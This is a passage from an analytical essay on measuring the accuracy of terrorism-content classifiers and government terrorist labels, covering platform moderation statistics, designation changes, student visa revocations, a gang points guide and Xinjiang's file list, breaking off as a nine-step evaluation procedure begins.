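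YouTube's and TikTok's percentages for automation aren't comparable either, because a person may still review a video that YouTube's software has detected, whereas TikTok's figure counts removals that nobody reviewed. TikTok's share rose slightly to 94.1% in the first half of 2026, on about 104 million removals, according to Drecksler (2026), an e-commerce newsletter editor. By then TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

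### Proactive rates and selective review

TikTok's proactive rate was 99.9% in each of five Middle Eastern and North African markets in late 2025, according to TechPlugged's *TikTok Removed 11.7 Million Videos Across the Middle East in Q4 2025*. The rate counts only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure recall.

If a platform removes 1,000 terrorist videos, 990 of which it found before anyone reported them, its proactive rate is 99%. That rate stays the same if another 9,000 terrorist videos remain online, but recall is then only 10%. The proactive rate would rise if users gave up on reporting. This is plausible, since the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content don't comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

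Checking removed posts is a selective review, like Mattheis's reading of 30 flagged documents, so it can be used to estimate precision but not recall. Estimating recall requires someone to sample posts that the system left up.

Meta began publishing precision figures, the share of removals that were correct, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures cover all of Meta's rules together, so precision on terrorist content could be much higher or lower.

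Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure and the precision figure describe the same mistakes. About one removal in ten was wrong, but the mistakes are a tiny share of all posts because most posts are harmless and stay up. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta still counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

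### Why appeals undercount errors

In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU appealed 86,075 removals under the policy on dangerous individuals and organizations. Meta restored 35,083 posts, or 41% of the number appealed. The equivalent figure for hateful conduct was 12%.

Dividing the 35,083 restorations by all 511,211 removals gives an apparent error rate of 7%. This treats every removal that nobody appealed as correct. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate would be 41%, or about 208,000 posts. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because people whose posts clearly broke the rules have less reason to appeal. (The figures are also slightly mismatched, since some appeals concern removals from earlier periods.)

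People may not appeal a mistake because they don't think it is worth the trouble, or because they are afraid to draw attention to a post that a company has linked to terrorism. Someone who filmed an air strike may be unable to appeal because they are dead or in prison. Meta also doesn't allow appeals where it has "extreme safety concerns", according to the terrorism page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and that exception could easily cover some terrorism decisions.

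An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the removal was right. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the platform, and eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This suggests that internal appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected, but the 52% doesn't apply to moderation in general, because the bodies reviewed only about 1,800 cases, presumably brought by unusually determined users.

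Counting restorations can also overstate the number of errors, for example when a platform restores a post because circumstances have changed. Meta acknowledges both problems and describes its *automation overturn rate*, the share of automated actions it later reverses, as only "directionally approximate".

Appeals by people who report posts can reveal content that a platform wrongly left up. Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from users who had reported a post that Meta then left up, and it removed about 190,000 posts as a result. However, these appeals don't cover posts that nobody reported, and supporters of a terrorist group are unlikely to report its propaganda in a private channel.

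### Prevalence

Prevalence estimates include content that the platform missed. YouTube takes a random sample of views and asks reviewers which of the videos broke its rules. In the second quarter of 2025, it estimated that such videos received 0.14% to 0.15% of views worldwide, excluding spam.

This measure is useful for estimating how much violating content people see, but it isn't a miss rate. One video with a million views counts as much as a million videos with one view each. A recruitment video that reaches only 50 sympathizers would barely change the result, although it might do more harm than a popular clip that glorifies a dead fighter. YouTube's figure also covers violations of all its rules, with no separate number for extremism.

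Prevalence figures also depend on how reviewers label the samples. Meta attributed increases in several of its prevalence figures in late 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Such changes could also alter a classifier's measured precision even if the classifier stayed the same.

Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence as well as to enforce its rules (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). This would allow larger samples, but if the models used for both tasks miss the same violations, they could leave a post up and then count it as harmless. Prevalence would then look lowest for the content the models detect least reliably.

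### Comparing the accuracy figures required by the EU

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common EU template that includes fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of these reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The figures are for all violating content, not just terrorist content.

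TikTok's recall of 94% is much higher than Facebook's 52%, but the two platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different sets of posts. The three figures are mathematically related, so they can be used to calculate what share of the posts in each test set broke the platform's rules.

Let *b* be that share, *A* accuracy, *p* precision and *r* recall. The posts that the system misses make up *b*(1 − *r*) of the set. It correctly flags *br*, and for every correct flag there are (1 − *p*)/*p* wrong ones. Misses and wrong flags together are all the errors, so

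1 − *A* = *b*[(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*].

For TikTok, this gives 0.082 = *b* × 0.085, so *b* is about 96%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each platform.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
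| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |

TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploads worldwide in late 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. A set in which 96% of posts break the rules is therefore very unlikely to be a random sample of uploads. It probably consists of posts that people or automated systems had already flagged, and recall measured on such a set would not count violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's 52% may be due to a harder test rather than a worse classifier.

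Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because its stated precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports. The other platforms may also have calculated their figures on different sets of posts, or averaged them across countries. If so, the implied shares are wrong, but the figures are no easier to compare.

Facebook's accuracy of 100% is a rounded figure, and a classifier can reach it while missing almost half the violating posts. If 5,000 of a million posts break the rules, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 2,600 of them, miss 2,400 and wrongly flag 108 other posts. It would be right about 99.75% of the million posts, which rounds to 100%.

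YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is so low that a program that flagged nothing would have almost exactly the same accuracy. Taken literally, that recall would mean that the roughly 30 million actions in YouTube's report came from about 20 billion violating items in six months. That is hard to believe, so YouTube may have defined recall unusually or made a reporting error.

Outsiders can't easily check these figures against other records. Platforms must also submit each moderation decision to a public EU database, but its totals often differ from those in the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for violations of YouTube's rules that YouTube found itself, excluding ads. They counted about 170,000 actions in the database and 30 million in YouTube's report.

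### The Home Office classifier

A British example shows how the base rate can change what an excellent test result means. In February 2018, the UK Home Office announced a program for detecting videos by the Islamic State, also known as Daesh. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* reported that the program could detect "94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy".

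Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018), the developer's own account, explains that 99.995% was the share of non-propaganda videos that the program correctly left alone, not its overall accuracy. The false positive rate was therefore 0.005%, or 50 in a million. The program's precision depends on how much propaganda a platform has.

| Per million videos | 1 in 100,000 is propaganda | 1 in 1,000 is propaganda |
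|---|---|---|
| Propaganda videos | 10 | 1,000 |
| Propaganda videos flagged | 9.4 | 940 |
| Other videos flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 16% | 95% |

The first column, in which five of every six flagged videos are innocent, seems more realistic for a large general platform. On a site used mainly by Islamic State supporters, nearly all the flags would be correct. The Home Office said that only 50 in a million randomly selected videos would need human review, but that figure counts only the false alarms. Reviewers would also have to look at the propaganda, since they can't know in advance which flags are correct.

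The false positive rate is also uncertain. Faculty tested the program on about 100,000 files, so a rate of 0.005% means it wrongly flagged at most about five. With five errors in 100,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.012%. If 1 in 100,000 videos is propaganda, precision could be between about 7% and 37%. Faculty also chose the threshold after seeing the results on these files, which may have made performance look slightly better than it would be on new ones.

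The 94% also depends on what counted as propaganda. One of the developers suggested to Channel 4 that homemade videos by individual supporters might not be included. If they weren't, the 94% would measure only how well the program found the group's official videos. If half of all videos were homemade and the program caught 20% of the homemade ones, its recall across all videos would be 57%.

The program can still be useful despite these problems. Faculty calculated that a site with 5 million uploads a day would get 250 false alarms, few enough for one analyst to check. A precision of 16% can be acceptable if a person watches every flagged video before the site acts on it. The same precision would be a much bigger problem if the site deleted flagged videos automatically. The Home Office promoted the tool as a way for platforms to stop videos before they appeared online.

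### Unequal errors across languages

Facebook's automation overturn rate for posts in the first half of 2025 ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. Meta also published a combined rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. The combined rate must cover many actions that the language table leaves out, probably including account removals. Quoting only the 4.1% would greatly understate how often Facebook reverses automated decisions about posts.

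A high overturn rate in a language can mean that the software makes more mistakes in that language, or that its speakers appeal more often. Google Maps' accuracy figures don't depend on appeals, because Google had people check a random sample of all contributions, including those its system left up. Accuracy was 72% in Maltese, 76% in Irish and 93% in English. Google calculated this by "assuming the human evaluation is the ground truth", so the figures measure how often the system agreed with the human reviewers.

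Maltese ranks worst on both services. Irish is second worst on Google Maps but has one of Facebook's lowest overturn rates, at 6.3%. Restaurant reviews are very different from political posts, so Facebook's software may handle Irish better. Or people who post in Irish may rarely appeal. The overturn rate can't show which explanation is right.

The EU template covers only the EU's official languages, so it leaves out Arabic, which is especially important for moderating posts about Islamic State or Hamas.

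The most detailed outside evidence on Arabic is *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), which Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating Arabic posts at much higher rates than Hebrew ones. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it was more likely to miss violations in Hebrew.

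In one case, a contractor working from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades mistakenly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, and posts about the mosque disappeared from the hashtag's search results. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta. It attributed part of the disparity to American designations, which cover several Palestinian groups, and part to Meta's own choices. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, which should help it find violations in Hebrew but doesn't make the Arabic classifier more accurate.

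### News, criticism and evidence of war crimes

BSR's review followed a 2021 Oversight Board decision. Facebook had removed a user's share of an Al Jazeera news report about a threat by Hamas's armed wing, and restored the post after the Board took up the case. In another 2021 case, Instagram had removed a post about the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Meta's rules allowed such discussion, but the company had lost track of that guidance for three years. In this case the written definition was adequate, but reviewers applied an incomplete version of it.

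These rulings can't provide an error rate, because the Board chooses difficult or important cases, but they can show how mistakes happen. In a 2022 case, Facebook had removed an Indian newspaper's Urdu report on a Taliban announcement about schools for girls. Meta's system had put the post in a queue for likely mistakes, but nobody reviewed it in time.

The Board has also examined Meta's decision, after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, to temporarily lower the scores at which its software removed posts. The software then took down a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and another of a woman being taken hostage in Israel. It also rejected the appeal over the hospital video without human review. Meta restored both videos with warning screens after the Board selected the cases.

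The Board's 2024 opinion led Meta to change its rule on the Arabic word *shaheed*, which is often translated as "martyr" but has several other uses. Meta had treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and it accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase in Meta's rules. Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they also contained signals of violence or broke another rule. Removing the same post could therefore count as correct before the change and as a mistake after it.

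A platform's decision can also stay in force after the rule behind it has been dropped. Meta said in 2025 that it would review banned accounts to make sure it was not enforcing "policies that no longer exist". Until a ban has been reviewed in this way, it is a poor reference label, as is an entry awaiting review in New York's gang database.

Videos of war crimes are particularly easy to mistake for propaganda, because both may show the same execution. In 2017, the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war, and other monitors found that YouTube had removed many channels documenting the conflict after introducing new detection software. YouTube restored some of them after complaints. Google acknowledged in a 2025 report that algorithms can't always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage.

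For *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content cited in its own reports and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. The people who posted them may have deleted some, so 11% isn't the platforms' error rate. The loss is still serious, because investigators had already judged these items worth citing. A court may never learn about footage that a platform blocked at upload.

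### The case for acting on imperfect labels

Platforms can reasonably reply that waiting for certainty would also do harm. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so human reviewers can't watch everything before it appears. Small sites have even fewer resources, and Islamic State supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, according to Home Office research reported by NDTV (2018).

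Suppose a post has probability *q* of being terrorist propaganda, leaving propaganda up does harm *M*, and removing a legitimate post does harm *F*. Removing the post does less expected harm than leaving it up if (1 − *q*)*F* is less than *qM*, that is, if *q* is greater than *F*/(*M* + *F*). If leaving propaganda up is four times as harmful as removing a legitimate post, the platform should remove anything with more than a 20% chance of being propaganda. Most of the posts just above that threshold would be legitimate.

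The best threshold for removing posts depends on how much harm is assigned to wrongful removals and to missed terrorist content, and the people harmed by each are usually different. A company under pressure over a terrorist attack may give little weight to a Syrian witness whose channel it removes. Human review can make the tradeoff less severe, because software can flag posts for review at a low threshold without deleting them.

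Recent evidence suggests that reducing enforcement can lead to more threats. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before and after Meta eased its moderation in 2025. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that violent threats rose sharply, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports a rise from 1,800 comments to 7,600. Political events could explain some of the rise, and threats against politicians differ from terrorist propaganda. But Meta's precision figures for the same year could not have revealed such an increase, because threatening comments that stay online don't count against precision.

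The case for quick removal is strongest for known propaganda, because matching can stop thousands of copies of a video that people have already examined. It is weaker for a new post whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Platforms also argue that they can restore a post removed by mistake, whereas a deportation is much harder to undo. That distinction holds for most posts, but a news report restored after a week may have lost its audience, and a witness may have kept no other copy of a deleted video.

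## When a government sets or changes the label

Platforms and visa officers often rely on official lists of terrorist groups. A *designation* is a government's formal act of putting a group on such a list. It comes closer to a settled fact than any other label in this field.

In the United States, the secretary of state designates foreign terrorist organizations after consulting the attorney general and the treasury secretary. The group must be foreign, it must engage in terrorism or have the capability and intent to do so, and its activity must threaten Americans or national security. A designated group has 30 days to challenge the decision in a federal appeals court, and it can later ask the secretary to revoke the designation. Judges check the procedure and the evidence of terrorism, but they have declined to rule on whether a group threatens national security.

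In Britain, a home secretary who believes that a group is "concerned in terrorism" can *proscribe* (ban) it, if Parliament approves. British law counts serious damage to property for a political cause as terrorism, so a group can be banned without attacking anyone. A banned group can ask the home secretary to lift the ban and, if refused, appeal to a special commission.

A designation can enter a screening system as a written rule. For example, American immigration law lets officials refuse a visa to a member of a designated group. A platform can copy an official list into its policy, as Meta's contractor did before blocking #AlAqsa. A designation can also enter through training data, if a classifier learns from posts that moderators removed under such a rule. If a group is later taken off the list, the classifier will probably keep flagging it until someone relabels the examples and retrains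 the model.

### Labels that change overnight

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The United States listed HTS as a terrorist organization in 2018 and removed it from the list on July 8, 2025, citing the group's announced dissolution and the new Syrian government's promise to fight terrorism. Britain kept its ban until October.

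A 2023 post praising HTS therefore stopped counting as praise for an American-designated group on July 8, 2025. In Britain, it counted as praise for a banned group for another three months. Neither the post nor its author had changed, though the government had reasons to think the group had.

Suppose a platform forbids praise for any group on the American list and tests its classifier on 1,000 posts. Of the 100 posts that break the rule, 40 praise HTS. The classifier flags 36 of those 40, 54 of the other 60, and 10 posts that don't break the rule.

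| | July 7, 2025 | July 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that praise a listed group | 100 | 60 |
| Posts that the classifier flags | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 54 |
| Precision | 90% | 54% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |

An evaluator can record both the date of the conduct and the date of the list, since which one matters depends on the decision. Under American law, revoking a designation doesn't affect cases about earlier conduct, so someone who sent HTS money in 2020 could still face prosecution. A moderator deciding whether to leave up a post from 2020 would probably use today's list.

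Palestine Action is a harder case because courts have disagreed about the ban itself. The group, founded in Britain, has targeted defense companies, banks and military sites, according to Ynetnews' *US hits Palestine Action with sanctions after years of anti-Israel direct action* (2026). The British ban took effect on July 5, 2025, two weeks after activists sprayed paint on two aircraft at an air force base. Once the ban began, displaying a placard supporting the group, which had been legal the day before, could lead to up to six months in prison.

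The High Court ruled in February 2026 that the ban on Palestine Action was unlawful, but left it in force while the government appealed. Five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling on June 15, calling the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). More than 700 cases against the group's supporters could then go ahead (The Jewish Chronicle, *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead*, 2026).

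| Date | Decision | Status of a placard supporting the group in London |
|---|---|---|
| July 4, 2025 | No ban yet | Legal |
| July 5, 2025 | Ban takes effect | Offense |
| February 2026 | High Court finds the ban unlawful | Offense, under a ban that a court has rejected |
| June 15, 2026 | Court of Appeal finds the ban lawful | Offense |

An annotator who labeled a photograph of that placard in March 2026 would have had to choose between the ban, which was still in force, and a court's view that it was unlawful. The June ruling may not be final, because the group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, has vowed to keep fighting the ban at the Supreme Court (Shehadi, 2026, *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules*). If she won, the court might treat the ban as invalid from the start, and labels that were correct when assigned would become wrong in retrospect. The American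 delisting of HTS did not change earlier labels in this way.

The British courts were reviewing a minister's decision, so they did not have to decide whether anyone holding a placard was a terrorist. The High Court accepted that a few of the group's actions met the legal definition of terrorism but still found the ban disproportionate. "Committed a terrorist act" and "is a terrorist organization" are therefore separate labels, even for the same group.

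On August 26, 2026, a second government, the United States, imposed sanctions on Palestine Action and other groups it calls far-left over alleged support for terrorism, according to *US sanctions Palestine Action and other 'far-left groups'* (Watkins, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration targets Palestine Action in far-left terror crackdown* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had pushed to focus counterterrorism on "far-left terror", which led Democrats to worry about politicization. A classifier that follows American lists may have to change its labels because Washington's priorities shift, whether or not the group has changed.

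### Whether a lawful designation is the ground truth

A government lawyer could reply that these changes are not a problem, because some official acts create the facts they announce. A group is designated once the minister designates it, just as a couple are married once a registrar marries them. The legislature has set the test, the group can appeal, and everybody can read the result. Labels from three crowdworkers with a one-sentence definition lack these safeguards. A visa officer also has to apply the law as it stands, not a scholar's theory of terrorism.

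This argument is right about the group's legal status. The list is the ground truth on whether a group was designated on a given day, so it would be odd to decide that question by vote.

But the list doesn't settle whether a particular person has a tie to the group. In an American criminal trial, a defendant accused of supporting a designated group may not challenge the designation, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knowingly gave the group material support. Similarly, an evaluator can accept the list and still demand evidence for each person's label.

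Laws also differ on which ties count. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court read the criminal ban on material support as allowing independent advocacy for a group. Immigration law is broader and covers endorsing terrorist activity. The same post could therefore count as support in a visa decision but not in a criminal trial, even when there is no disagreement about the group.

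Checking a classifier only against the list can hide errors in how it judges people. Suppose a program is right 99% of the time about which group a post mentions, but only 70% of the time about whether the author endorses that group. An evaluator who tests only the first task would report 99% accuracy, although the visa decision depends on the second.

### How officials selected students for deportation

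Officials told Axios that "Catch and Revoke" involved AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of accounts. Court records describe what people did in much more detail than what software did. The fullest description is in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a case that Stanford University's student newspaper and an anonymous former student brought in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

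After President Trump issued two executive orders in January 2025, an intelligence office at ICE received more than 5,000 names of people involved in protests about Israel. At least three quarters of the leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews.

| Step | Who acted | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
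| Review of names | ICE analysts | More than 5,000 |
| Written report | ICE analysts | About 100 to 200 |
| Referral to the State Department | A senior ICE official | About 10 to 50 |

State Department officials then recommended what to do. Only Rubio could make the determination needed to deport someone on foreign policy grounds.

People made the decisions at each of these steps. Software may have helped them find posts. It may also have had a larger role elsewhere, since the White House adviser Stephen Miller said in November 2025 that the State Department had revoked "tens of thousands of visas". But the account includes no software outputs that anyone could score.

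The analysts also lacked a definition of the label. Peter Hatch, the office's most senior official, testified that he received no direction on what "supporting terrorist organizations" meant. His analysts looked for indicators, from statements in favor of a terrorist leader to donations. Hatch said that an analyst "does not make the judgment" about whether the activity really supports terrorism.

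John Armstrong, the consular official who wrote recommendations to Rubio, had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism, although his department publishes a definition. When lawyers asked him which statements could count against a visa holder, he said the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" was basically a call for genocide. He said denouncing Zionism or calling for an arms embargo on Israel could count. When asked about a call to limit military aid, he replied, "In my opinion, yes." He said calling Israel an apartheid state might count, depending on the rest of the case.

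These answers resemble the labels of a single annotator working without guidelines. Röttger's experiment suggests that other officials might have answered quite differently, but the department could have found out only by giving several of them the same cases.

### A penalty that didn't require the label

Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate student and permanent resident, was the first well-known target. The evidence in ICE's report on him included an article from Canary Mission, the website that supplied most of the names. Armstrong noted in the memo that the Department of Homeland Security had found no other ground for deporting Khalil, such as material support for terrorism. Rubio then determined that Khalil's presence undermined American policy against antisemitism. The White House press secretary publicly said Khalil had sided with "Hamas terrorists".

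The file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, contained less evidence. She had coauthored an opinion piece criticizing the university's response to student resolutions about Gaza. ICE's report linked the piece to the suspension of a pro-Palestinian student group over signs depicting weapons, but analysts could not find matching images. The referral letter included no claim of a direct connection between Öztürk and the group.

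In both cases the government publicly associated a student with terrorism but used a legal power that didn't require proof of the association. Rubio's determinations are therefore poor reference labels for "supports Hamas", and a classifier trained on them would learn to predict which students the government wanted to remove.

Both sides accepted that 25% to 30% of referrals involving temporary visa holders did not lead to a revocation or a finding that the person was deportable. The other 70% to 75% is the share of referrals that the State Department acted on. Someone could mistake this figure for precision, but it doesn't measure how often the person referred supported terrorism. Some of the unsuccessful referrals had only gone back to Homeland Security for more information. Judge William Young, who heard an earlier case in Boston, found that officials almost universally approved the names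 that analysts passed up. His finding and the 70% to 75% figure may cover different sets of referrals.

The names that analysts dropped are not confirmed negatives either. The original list included American citizens, whom ICE cannot deport, and the analysts focused on noncitizens who had protested. Dropping a citizen's name is not evidence of that person's views, so the roughly 95% of names without a report can't be used to estimate a false positive rate.

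### What the American courts decided

On August 28, 2026, Judge Noël Wise ruled for The Stanford Daily on six of its eight claims, according to the newspaper's article *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration* (2026). Wise declared two legal provisions unconstitutional when the government applies them to protected speech. One lets the secretary of state make noncitizens deportable for otherwise lawful speech if he personally determines that they compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. The other lets him revoke a visa at his discretion.

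Her first reason was that the provisions let officials punish people for their viewpoint. The government conceded that the provisions restricted speech by viewpoint and content, and Wise found that it had not shown they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Her second reason, which is closer to the problem of labeling, was that the law was too vague for a noncitizen to tell which statements were safe. The State Department's manual allows officials to revoke a visa over "derogatory information" but doesn't define the term. Annotators asked to apply that standard would also have difficulty telling which statements it covers.

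Wise did not rule on whether Khalil, Öztürk or anyone else supported Hamas. She did not need to, because if the government may not deport people for protected speech, a correct label doesn't make the deportation lawful.

Young had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, and both sides agreed that Wise could rely on his findings of fact. The two judges examined different legal questions on largely the same evidence, so her ruling also isn't independent confirmation of how officials behaved.

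The government says it has no policy of deporting people for their opinions, and several officials testified to this. It also told Wise that the secretary has "completely unfettered, unreviewable discretion" to revoke visas. Rubio argues that nobody has a right to a student visa, so the government should be able to withdraw one if it learns something that would have led it to refuse the application. This argument defends the penalty, and if it succeeds, the government won't have to prove that a student supports a terrorist group.

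Wise's declaration did not end the deportation cases. She could not block the deportation provision, because Congress allows only the Supreme Court to do that. The government has appealed, and the Ninth Circuit has agreed to speed up the appeal, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal*.

Three months after her ruling, on November 28, 2026, Immigration Judge Robert Lundberg ruled that the government could deport Badar Khan Suri, an Indian researcher at Georgetown University who had opposed the war in Gaza. Suri's lawyers announced the decision on November 30. Its text is not public, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Badar Khan Suri set to be deported over criticism of Gaza war*. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, not the independent judiciary. Suri has until December 28 to appeal to a board in the same department.

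Suri's wife is the daughter of a former adviser to the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh (Dominican Republic Post, *US judge rules pro-Palestinian scholar Badar Khan Suri can be deported*, 2026). The marriage is a real connection, but it doesn't show that Suri belongs to Hamas or sympathizes with it. Rubio had ended Suri's visa on foreign policy grounds, and Suri's lawyers argued that the law was unconstitutional because it permits deportation for lawful speech. Without the text of the ruling, nobody outside the case can tell whether Lundberg made any finding about Suri's own relationship to Hamas.

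In a separate case about Suri's detention, a federal judge released him in 2025 after finding that he could probably show the arrest was retaliation for protected speech. An appeals court upheld the release, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling. The case could end with Suri free from detention but still deportable, again without a decision on whether a label such as "Hamas supporter" fits him.

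These cases are good evidence of how officials use a label and how people challenge it, but not of how often the label is wrong. People with lawyers and public support are more likely to have their cases examined, and the evidence in their cases may be weaker or stronger than average. Even if every famous case was a mistake, the share of mistakes among tens of thousands of revocations could be high or low.

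### Points for tattoos and clothing

In March 2025, the Trump administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans who belonged to Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The State Department had designated the gang a terrorist organization the month before. This time the penalty did depend on membership, and immigration officers used a points guide, later disclosed in court, to establish it. Some of its items were:

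| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Admitting membership to a law enforcement officer | 10 |
| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia, drawings or clothing known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Social media posts displaying the gang's symbols | 2 |
| Group photographs with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |
| Frequently associating with known members | 2 |

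Eight or more points were enough for an officer to label someone a member. With six or seven, an officer could still apply the label after consulting a supervisor and the agency's lawyers. Five or fewer were not enough. Officers also had to consult them if all the points came from symbols and associations.

A tattoo and a basketball jersey could therefore be worth eight points. Like Boston's system for gang members, the guide adds up items that may not be independent. One online photograph of a man in that jersey, with his tattoo visible, could earn points for the tattoo, the clothing and the post, ten in total. One person's label can also lead to another's through association. If officers wrongly label two housemates as members, a third man who lives with them, spends time with them and appears in their photographs has six points for that alone.

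Whether a tattoo deserves four points depends on how much more common it is among members than among other people. Suppose 1% of the Venezuelans officers check are members, and crown, star or clock tattoos are found on 30% of members and 20% of the others. If officers checked 10,000 people, 30 members and 1,980 others would have such a tattoo, so having one would raise the probability of membership from 1% to only 1.5%. If the tattoos were equally common in both groups, having one would not change the probability.

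The sociologist Rebecca Hanson and other researchers who study Venezuelan crime told a federal court that Tren de Aragua, unlike the Central American gang MS-13, has no tattoos that identify its members. Some American police documents list crowns, stars and trains as signs of the gang, but those documents record what officers believe, and they may have influenced one another.

The government replied that it had vetted the men carefully. Robert Cerna, an ICE official, said under oath that officers had not relied on tattoos alone. His statement is consistent with the guide, in which a tattoo alone counts for only four points, but it doesn't address the objection that clothing and photographs may be just as uninformative.

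CBS News found no criminal record for about three quarters of the 238 Venezuelans whom the United States sent to a prison in El Salvador that month. That is alarming, but it doesn't show how many of the labels were wrong, because gang members can avoid conviction and people with convictions may have no gang ties. To estimate the guide's error rate, someone would have to check independently whether a sample of people with high and low scores were gang members.

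In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that the government must give people notice and a chance to challenge their removal under the act before it removes them. The justices did not decide whether any of the men belonged to the gang. The men already in El Salvador had been sent there before they could dispute the label.

### The files behind a terrorism label

Outsiders can rarely check a state's reference labels, but a leaked police database from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, made this possible. It included a list of about 50,000 files that police had classified as "violent and terrorist". A phone app compared a digital fingerprint of each file on a resident's phone with the fingerprints on the list, and a match could lead to an interrogation.

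Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the list in 2023. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in the regional capital, Ürümqi, carried out nearly 11 million searches of about 1.2 million phones. They found roughly 1,000 different files from the list on about 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch used metadata, such as file names, to work out what the files were.

| Apparent content of the files found on phones | Share |
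|---|---|
| Common Islamic religious material, including readings from the Quran | 57% |
| Violent content | About 9% |
| Calls for violence | About 4% |
| Not identifiable | 28% |

About 13% of these files appeared to be violent or to call for violence. Even if every unidentified file did too, the share would be 41%. The state therefore seems to have mislabeled most of these files, unless "violent and terrorist" includes ordinary religious practice.

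This is much more direct evidence than a court case, because Human Rights Watch compared the labels with the material they described. But the percentages apply to the files that police found on phones, not to all 50,000 on the list. Quran recitations are probably far more common on people's phones than execution videos, so they would make up a larger share of the matches than of the list. File names can also be misleading, since a religious title could conceal a call to violence.

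The app may have made almost no errors by the police's standard, since matching fingerprints is simple for a computer. If a resident's phone contained a listed recitation of the Quran, an evaluator who used the list as the reference label would count the resulting flag as correct.

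## A procedure for evaluating and reporting such a classifier

No published standard covers the whole task of evaluating a classifier for a disputed label, but several proposals cover parts of it, such as how to document annotation or sample rare cases. The nine steps below combine these proposals with lessons from annotation experiments, gang lists and platform statistics. Steps without a cited source are a synthesis, not established practice.

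All nine steps use the same invented example, in which a system screens 1,000,000 public social media accounts for support of terrorism and flags 1,000 of them.

### Step 1: State the claim

The evaluator first writes down what a flag means. It could mean that the account contains certain posts, or that its owner belongs to a group, sympathizes with it or will commit violence.

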